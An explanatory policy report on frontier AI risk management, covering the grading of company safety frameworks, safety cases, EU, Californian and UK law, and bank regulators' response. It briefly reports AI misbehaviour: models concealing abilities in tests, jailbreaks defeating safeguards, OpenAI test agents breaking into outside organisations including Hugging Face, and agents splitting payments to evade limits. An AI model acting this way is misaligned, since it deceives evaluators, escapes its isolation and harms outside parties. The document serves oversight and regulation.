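None of the twelve frameworks included this kind of justification for its safeguards, or a measurable target such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The developers have a reasonable excuse, because they can measure what a model does in a test but would have to guess the number of attackers and the 0.1%. If the true figure were 1%, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts. Still, a developer that picks a safeguard implicitly accepts some level of risk, and without the calculation outsiders can't tell what that level is.

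### Risk compared with what?

Many developers avoid estimating absolute risk by asking how much risk a model adds. This "marginal risk" depends on the baseline, and companies have used several, including their own previous model, the world before AI and their competitors' models. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But they can compare it with trains that have run for decades, while an AI company's baseline may be a model released a month earlier.

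A moving baseline can hide a large increase. If each new model is only 10% riskier than the last, every release looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high:

1.1^10 = 2.6

Comparisons with competitors are a further problem. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI also had a clause on marginal risk. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for doing so. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

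The argument for these clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one, leaving the total risk about the same. This could well be true of any single company, but each of the 2,000 farmers who wash out their milking parlours could make the same argument about polluting the river. When one developer lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for all the others, and no company is responsible for the total risk.

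### Arguing that a model is safe

Some developers also justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them in other industries. Google DeepMind's framework uses them for some risks, and Anthropic's earlier policy called for an "affirmative case". For frontier AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms:

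- **Inability.** The model cannot do the harmful thing. The evidence is a set of failed tests, which prove little if the testers did not get the best out of the model or if it concealed its ability.
- **Control.** The model could do it, but safeguards would stop the model or its user. This is hard to show for misuse. In one public competition, people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that companies were already selling.
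- **Alignment.** The model might get past the safeguards, but it is unlikely to try. Researchers have few reliable ways to establish this.

A safety case has a clear advantage over a register entry because the developer must write down what has to be true for the controls to work. A register might have listed the controls on OpenAI's July 2026 security test as "isolated environment: effective". In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to argue that the agents could not reach outside systems or one another, and a reviewer could have asked how it knew.

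Ziosi and colleagues also report serious doubts about safety cases, which engineers developed for mature systems whose failures they understood. The method is less useful when risks are numerous, badly defined or hard to model, and no argument can rule out a risk that nobody has thought of. A long document may then create more confidence than it should. Because the developer writes the safety case, it will naturally look for evidence in favour. It would be sensible to pay somebody else to write the case against.

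Some researchers want a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in service. That would reintroduce likelihood and impact into the assessment, but someone would first have to decide what level is acceptable.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It got 0% if it never mentioned the subject and 25% if it partly addressed it, and wording such as "we may" earned less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. One person first marked three of the areas and another marked the fourth, then two colleagues checked all the marks.

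| Area | Median | Highest score | Best marks from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, Google DeepMind got 20%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The final column gives the scores of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on every criterion. It would score 75% in governance, so good practices exist that most companies have not adopted. It would score only 39% in analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do analysis well.

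Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance that an outsider could verify, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16%. Several companies set a threshold for how severe an outcome would have to be. xAI's was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI's was much higher. But none stated how likely such an outcome could be before it became unacceptable, which a complete tolerance also requires. No company described a process for choosing its tolerance.

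Almost all of the twelve companies scored 0% on whether they look for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and none scored above 10%. All twelve scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers write. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the researchers were assessing them, and both frameworks became vaguer in places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of AI research moving twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI replaced a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards with a statement that it may share documents with them. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but neither company published a log explaining them.

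### Safety or paperwork

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grades apply only to documents. Amazon got the highest mark for security because it spent nearly three pages describing its arrangements, including its encryption standards. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can earn marks for having a threshold even if it is too high for anything to reach. A company can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results.

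The benchmark comes from a framework that SaferAI itself proposed, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind all 780 marks, so readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced.

Nobody has shown that companies with better frameworks have fewer accidents. The Environment Agency's experience with factories is discouraging, since inspectors' scores for a site's procedures were only weakly related to its spills. In AI, the two companies with the highest scores are also the two whose agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. This is weak evidence against the grading, because both companies run some of the most capable agents and disclosed what happened. A company with less capable agents, or one that disclosed less, could have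 a clean record without being safer.

The grades are better evidence of accountability. A company that promises to take "appropriate" measures can hardly break that promise, and a regulator has nothing to enforce. A low score therefore shows that outsiders would struggle to hold the company accountable, even if its engineers are very careful.

### Problems at each stage

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues look at the same weaknesses from the perspective of risk management. They list 39 unsolved problems and sort them by whether experts disagree on an answer, established methods do not fit frontier AI, or people know roughly what to do but are not doing it well. The table gives an example of each, where the list has one.

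| Stage | Experts disagree | Established methods fit badly | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | – | Tying acceptable risk to actual harm | Listing foreseeable misuses |
| Identification | How well new safeguards work in practice | Finding events that have no precedent | Looking beyond capabilities to tools, access and users |
| Analysis | How much access outside testers need | Feeding test results into a model of the risk | Keeping testers independent of the company that pays them |
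| Evaluation | – | Adding up risks of very different kinds | Deciding who may approve internal use |
| Mitigation | Making a model forget something permanently | Keeping monitoring accurate as models and users change | Making incident reports lead to repairs |

Nearly half of the 39 problems come from established methods that fit frontier AI badly. Safety engineers, for example, rank precautions by how reliable they expect them to be. At the warehouse, storing a less poisonous pesticide would rank first, the bund second and a warning sign last. For an AI model, the equivalent of the safer pesticide is removing dangerous material from the training data. This seems to work for some complicated science, but it works much less well for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. A developer therefore cannot assume that the precaution built in earliest is the most reliable.

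Disagreement among experts is concentrated in the analysis stage, where it accounts for five of the 11 problems, compared with none of the ten in planning. This fits the grading study, in which analysis had the lowest ceiling. More research could help with analysis, but a company does not need it to decide who may approve the internal use of a new model, or to stop choosing its own auditors and vetoing what they publish.

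Some problems fit more than one category. Ziosi and colleagues classify inconsistent baselines for marginal risk as poor implementation, which implies that companies could fix the problem by applying known methods better. But the inconsistency looks at least as much like a conflict of interest, since each company can pick the baseline that suits it.

### What the law asks for

The EU asks for the most detailed assessment. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can demonstrate that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories agree, among other things, to:

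- give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that includes the reasons for releasing it
- model how each risk could lead to harm, and estimate its likelihood and severity
- decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people manage to evade
- bring in independent assessors under certain conditions, and keep monitoring the model after release.

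The safety margin is a good idea that the companies' own frameworks often lack. But the Code lets developers state a risk estimate in almost any form, including a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a risk matrix entry of "unlikely" and "high". Developers also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. A signatory could therefore follow the Code and still produce an estimate that nobody can compare with another company's.

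California's law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, secure their models and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

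As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 is another law modeled on California's.

### The first year in California

California's SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and others, describes it as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the results. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The alternatives were to write detailed rules before anybody knew which ones would work, or to wait until something went badly wrong.

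During that first year, risks that had been hypothetical became documented incidents, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. The Carnegie report still leaves some basic questions open: which companies to cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California build up independent testing and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors to the report now work for organisations with a stake in the answers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

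Companies can be fined for breaking the promises in their frameworks, so one that promises to test every three months takes on a legal risk that one promising to test "as appropriate" avoids. If California accepts vague frameworks, it will reward the language that Stelling and colleagues marked down. It is also unclear what would count as a violation.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Developers often use their most advanced models internally for some time before releasing them. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an incident during a test. The July attack on Hugging Face began in this kind of test.

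California's rules cover more of the risk from internal use. A developer's framework must address this risk, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments. The state still depends on the developer's own account. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve public releases, and that some researchers suspect there is often no proper procedure. They suggest borrowing from the rules for dangerous pathogens and experimental reactors, which require a licence for the laboratory work itself, even before there is a product.

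### The missing threshold in Britain

The UK has no law of either kind. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when companies agree, and it has no power to act if its findings differ from theirs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in these arrangements. The missing measures include powers to see models and halt their deployment, controls on internal use and training, compulsory incident reports, and stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after publishing.

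The first item on the list is the absence of any definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds. The graders found the same gap in the companies' frameworks, but the committee thinks that the government, rather than the companies, should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. That seems right, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not the companies' shareholders. A national limit would also end the comparison with competitors, because it would not change when one developer cut its safeguards.

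Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so this reply should come by mid-January 2027. Ministers have so far been reluctant to name a tolerable level of failure even for mortgages. If they set a limit on harm from AI, measured in deaths or pounds, developers could not use capability tests alone to show that they met it. They would also have to estimate how often the tested capabilities lead to harm.

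## Whether the methods transfer to frontier AI

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on acceptable risk decades ago. Anyone who wants AI regulators to do the same, or to borrow registers, scores or inspections from older industries, needs four things to be true:

1. Other industries also faced hazards that were new and poorly understood.
2. Their regulators' methods reduced the harm.
3. The reduction came from features that AI regulators can copy.
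4. Frontier AI does not differ from those industries in a way that would make the features useless.

### Adapting established risk management

The most direct supporters of transfer want developers to use standard techniques with some changes. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review ten techniques from other safety-critical industries. These include risk matrices, the Delphi method and bow-tie diagrams, which show an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They say developers should not skip these techniques, which would be obvious to a risk manager in another industry, even though they would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

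In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose modelling a developer's whole risk management process on those used in older industries. The developer chooses a risk tolerance, then translates it into pairs of measurable thresholds. In a hypothetical example, if a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must stop 95% of attempts at misuse. SaferAI's grading of companies' safety frameworks grew out of this work.

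AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) accepts that AI has an unusual combination of traits, but finds a precedent to learn from for each one. AI risk changes quickly, as financial risk does, and often involves an adversary, as in cyber security. It covers many kinds of harm, as a large company's risks do, and much of the harm falls on outsiders, as with pollution. The article suggests, for example, that a developer copy banks by giving each kind of risk one owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee.

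That advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but each older method also depends on conditions in its own industry. Banks can revise their estimates quickly because markets produce new prices every second. Environmental regulators can assess harm to outsiders, but often through studies that take years. A developer that revised its estimates as often as banks do, without a similar supply of data, would have little new evidence for each revision. If it relied on studies as long as those in toxicology, the model would be replaced before they were finished.

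### New hazards in older industries

In *New rules?*, written for the research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) compare UK regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They list five reasons why AI is hard to regulate: its supply chains are complex, its uses are unpredictable, it changes over time, its workings are opaque, and nobody knows how large its benefits will be. They argue that none of these is unique to AI.

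Medicine offers good evidence that risk registers can miss serious hazards. In the 1930s an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulphanilamide that turned out to be poisonous, and the deaths led to a new federal law. Around 1960 doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. Britain then passed the Medicines Act of 1968. No risk register of the time would have listed either hazard.

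But in both cases the regulators learned from the disaster, which is a poor precedent for a hazard whose first disaster could be far larger. Davies and Smakman agree that regulation has usually followed harm, and want AI regulators to start earlier. Their example is the Climate Change Act 2008, which Parliament passed to prevent future damage and later tightened, raising the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The Act is a good example of a law that Parliament can update without replacing it. But by 2008 scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air for 50 years, and AI regulators have no comparable record of measurements.

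### Whether harm fell

Some of the best evidence that risk-based methods work comes from American workplaces. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, chose some of its inspections at random, which let Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measure the effect of those inspections in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%.

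They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would do the most good. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting those with the highest scores, meaning those likely to have the most injuries. Black and Baldwin's example of Millco and Scatterco shows how targeting the highest scores could do much worse in other cases.

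The predictions relied on past injury records from many workplaces. The evidence that OPRA or risk matrices reduced harm is much weaker.

Flying has become safer by a much larger margin. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Regulation presumably contributed, but so did better engines, radar and pilot training. Investigators also had hundreds of crashes to learn from.

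### Which features did the work

Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies must show that their products meet it, and inspectors keep checking. AI companies mainly police themselves. Europe and California have since made parts of this self-policing compulsory, but neither has set a limit on acceptable risk.

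The features that safe industries share are not necessarily what made them safe. Banks had inspections, scores and capital rules before 2008, and many failed anyway. A study of four industries with good reputations can't show which features mattered, because it includes no industry that used the same methods and stayed dangerous.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to choose models for AI more systematically. They scored US federal agencies on five measures:

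- how many restrictions their rules contain
- the share of staff with doctorates
- large fines on big companies
- how often their rules mention risk assessment
- how often their rules mention assessing uncertainty.

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The researchers offer the list as a guide to what to study next and say it isn't an endorsement. None of the measures records whether an agency prevented any harm. The researchers also planned to measure how much each agency deals with rare catastrophes, which is arguably what matters most for frontier AI, but dropped this measure because they couldn't get valid results.

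Davies and Smakman would adopt regulatory institutions more than risk calculations. They want independent regulators with legal powers and enough money to lead the design of safety tests, rather than leaving that to companies. They would not also give a safety regulator a duty to promote growth, because they found that such duties in medicines and finance could compromise safety without much public benefit. They also recommend outside bodies to hold regulators to account, monitoring after release, and a way for injured people to complain.

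Davies and Smakman's best argument rests on their finding that regulators often need legal powers to learn more about AI. Governments often say they need to know more before they regulate it, but a government that waits for this evidence may wait a long time.

Copying an institution from another field still leaves a lot to work out. In the UK, doctors and patients can report side effects through the Yellow Card scheme, and a new drug usually carries a black triangle on its packaging for five years to show that it is being closely monitored. The drug's composition stays the same during that time, but a developer will probably replace a frontier model several times over the same period.

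### Supervising AI companies continuously

Regulators of frontier AI could also copy bank supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such supervisors receive some reports daily, meet managers regularly and can demand almost any document. They mainly check how a bank manages its risks, and go through the underlying data when an answer looks wrong.

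Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervising AI companies in a similar way, with a supervisor who can delay, change or reverse the release of a model. Supporters argue that a company can prepare for a predictable inspection, that outsiders need years to understand a complicated organisation, and that the danger can grow between fixed reviews. A supervisor could read the records of what agents did in a test, or repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Supervision would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

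The attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of what such a supervisor could add. Someone reading the records daily might have shortened the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. To prevent the attack, the supervisor would have had to question the test's isolation before the test began, which requires a willingness to ask awkward questions as well as access.

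Bank supervisors haven't always asked those questions. Northern Rock's supervisors rarely met the bank, and RBS failed despite getting far more attention from its own. Constant contact can also lead supervisors to see things as the company does, or to hope for a job there. Regulators try to limit this by rotating staff, making them wait before joining a firm they have supervised, and examining one issue across several firms at once. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same, though it would probably struggle to match their salaries.

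### Seven conditions

Researchers who think the older methods need major changes mostly argue that AI does differ in crucial ways. Jackson and colleagues object that engineers' risk models need a list of the ways a system can fail, and Ziosi and colleagues find that established methods fit AI badly at every stage of risk management. Both groups want to adapt the methods rather than abandon them. How much a method needs to change depends on which conditions it relies on.

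| Condition | Tool that depends on it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable firms | Ranking firms to decide whom to inspect | A handful of leading developers |
| Loss records | Scores that represent a likelihood; expected losses | Few incidents, and no reliable rate |
| Capital that absorbs losses | Capital surcharges scaled to risk | Covers financial losses only |
| Orderly closure of a failed firm | Tolerance for some failures | No established procedure |
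| Tested controls | Net risk; lighter duties for well-run firms | Safeguards that people keep defeating |
| Access to information | Every score; continuous supervision | Partial, and different in each country |
| Reversibility | Early approval followed by monitoring | Depends on how the developer releases the model |

**Comparable firms.** APRA needed scores because it couldn't study hundreds of firms closely. If six developers worked at the frontier, a regulator with a staff of 120 could assign 20 people to each and would not need a ranking to choose whom to visit. But it would have fewer firms to compare. The auditors who examined the FSA's work on Northern Rock could compare it with five similar cases, but a developer well ahead of its rivals has no close equal. If frontier abilities become cheap enough for hundreds of companies, the regulator will need a ranking again.

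**Loss records.** A clean record says surprisingly little when it is short. Suppose developers had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release carried an independent 5% chance of one, a record this good would still turn up about one time in 20:

0.95^60 = 0.046

The record of 60 models makes a risk well above 5% per release unlikely, but it is consistent with both a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. The next model will also be more capable than those 60.

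**Capital.** A bank's losses and capital are both money, so an extra pound of capital covers a pound of losses. An AI developer with £10 billion in reserve could compensate a hospital for a cyberattack, and the fear of losing the money might make the developer more careful. But the reserve itself would not make the model safer or bring back patients who had died.

**Orderly closure.** APRA could accept some failures because a firm can usually close without its customers losing everything. In Britain, the Bank of England is responsible for ensuring this. A bankrupt AI developer may stop paying the people who guard its models and watch for misuse, and a buyer with lower standards could acquire the models. A regulator would need to decide in advance who would take charge of the models. This would not prevent the serious damage a model can do while its developer is solvent.

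**Tested controls.** An engineer can fill a bund with water to see whether it leaks, and the result holds until the wall cracks. Testers can also attack an AI model's safeguards. Even if they fail, someone may later find an attack that works, and the same safeguard may have to contain a more capable model. A low net risk score that depends on such a safeguard therefore deserves less trust than one that depends on a bund.

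**Access to information.** Unlike a long record of losses, access to information is a condition that a legislature can create. Bank supervisors have the legal power to demand documents, while Britain's AI Security Institute needs a company's consent to test its models. However, access only gives a supervisor what somebody already knows. A developer may not know that its own model has a dangerous ability, in which case the supervisor will have to look for it too.

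**Reversibility.** If a medicine proves dangerous, the UK's medicines regulator can withdraw its authorisation. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the developer has published the model, or a thief has copied it, people can keep using it for as long as they want. Early approval with monitoring is therefore much safer for models that run only on the developer's computers, as long as any harm they cause isn't permanent.

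### Frontier AI as a hazard to banks

Financial regulators had to deal with frontier AI in 2026 because hackers could use it to attack banks. In May the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury judged in *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply. They wanted boards to understand the danger, and firms to fix weaknesses sooner, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from an attack. They noted in a footnote that their existing resilience rules already covered these expectations.

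In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20, also proposed non-binding "sound practices" for the AI agents that banks themselves use. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), firms would limit what agents can do and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain size. An agent could get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones.

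Later that month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further, saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that this was the first time she had signalled a need for rules specific to AI. She was doubting whether the Bank's own methods would transfer, but only to agents.

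By August Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and Governor of the Bank of England, was calling the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once, or a supplier they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He also wanted firms to be able to rebuild essential systems on empty machines (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

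In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes most of what the UK authorities are doing about it:

| Tool | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Stress test | A frontier AI scenario in the 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and disruption |
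| Security testing | An update to CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do |
| Exercises | A rehearsal in December of how authorities would handle several AI incidents at once |
| Information sharing | A forum, begun in July, for regulators and firms with access to advanced models |
| Guidance | A consultation until 26 February 2027 on how existing rules apply to cyber risk |
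| Survey | 88% of responding firms expect a moderate or high effect on their risks within two years |

All of these tools can be used without estimating the probability of an AI-assisted attack. The 88% is a count of opinions, which may help to justify preparing but is weak evidence of how often attacks will succeed. In July the Bank wasn't sure whether better AI would help attackers more than defenders, but it could still plan a stress test.

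### Low scores that add up to a break-in

Frontier AI creates a problem for one scoring method. Security teams usually rate each software flaw by severity and repair the worst first. But AI models can combine several lower-rated flaws to get into a system, according to Mondaq's report on an FCA review, published on 2 September, of how financial firms were preparing for frontier AI. For example, one flaw might reveal an employee's username, another might allow unlimited guesses at the password, and a third might connect that employee's account to the payments system.

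A thousand minor flaws in a bank's systems form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Human testers could examine very few of these combinations, so rating each flaw separately may have worked well enough while attackers were also human. But even if each rating is accurate, a bank relying on them can make the wrong repairs first. Firms are now also considering how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, what else the attacker would need, and which services depend on the system.

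Repairing everything faster would solve only part of the problem, because a rushed update can itself cause a failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The FCA's review also found that AI could discover real flaws faster than firms' staff could deal with them.

### Protecting banks and controlling developers

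The financial regulators' response supports Davies and Smakman's case for permanent institutions. The regulators already had powers, staff and general rules, so they could tell banks what to do in May without waiting for Parliament. They also knew whom to call. Setting up a new body first would have taken a government most of the year.

The banking example is much weaker evidence that the methods would work on AI developers. A bank supervisor can make a bank replace old software, but it doesn't decide which AI models developers build or release. The tools were also made for banks. There are hundreds of banks, they have capital and recovery plans, and their supervisors have known them for years. Bailey noted in his letter that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial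 stability*.

Nobody yet knows whether the response has made banks safer. The stress test with the AI scenario will not take place until 2027. Attackers may have far more capable models by then, so the Bank will have to base the scenario on either the models it knows or a guess about future ones.
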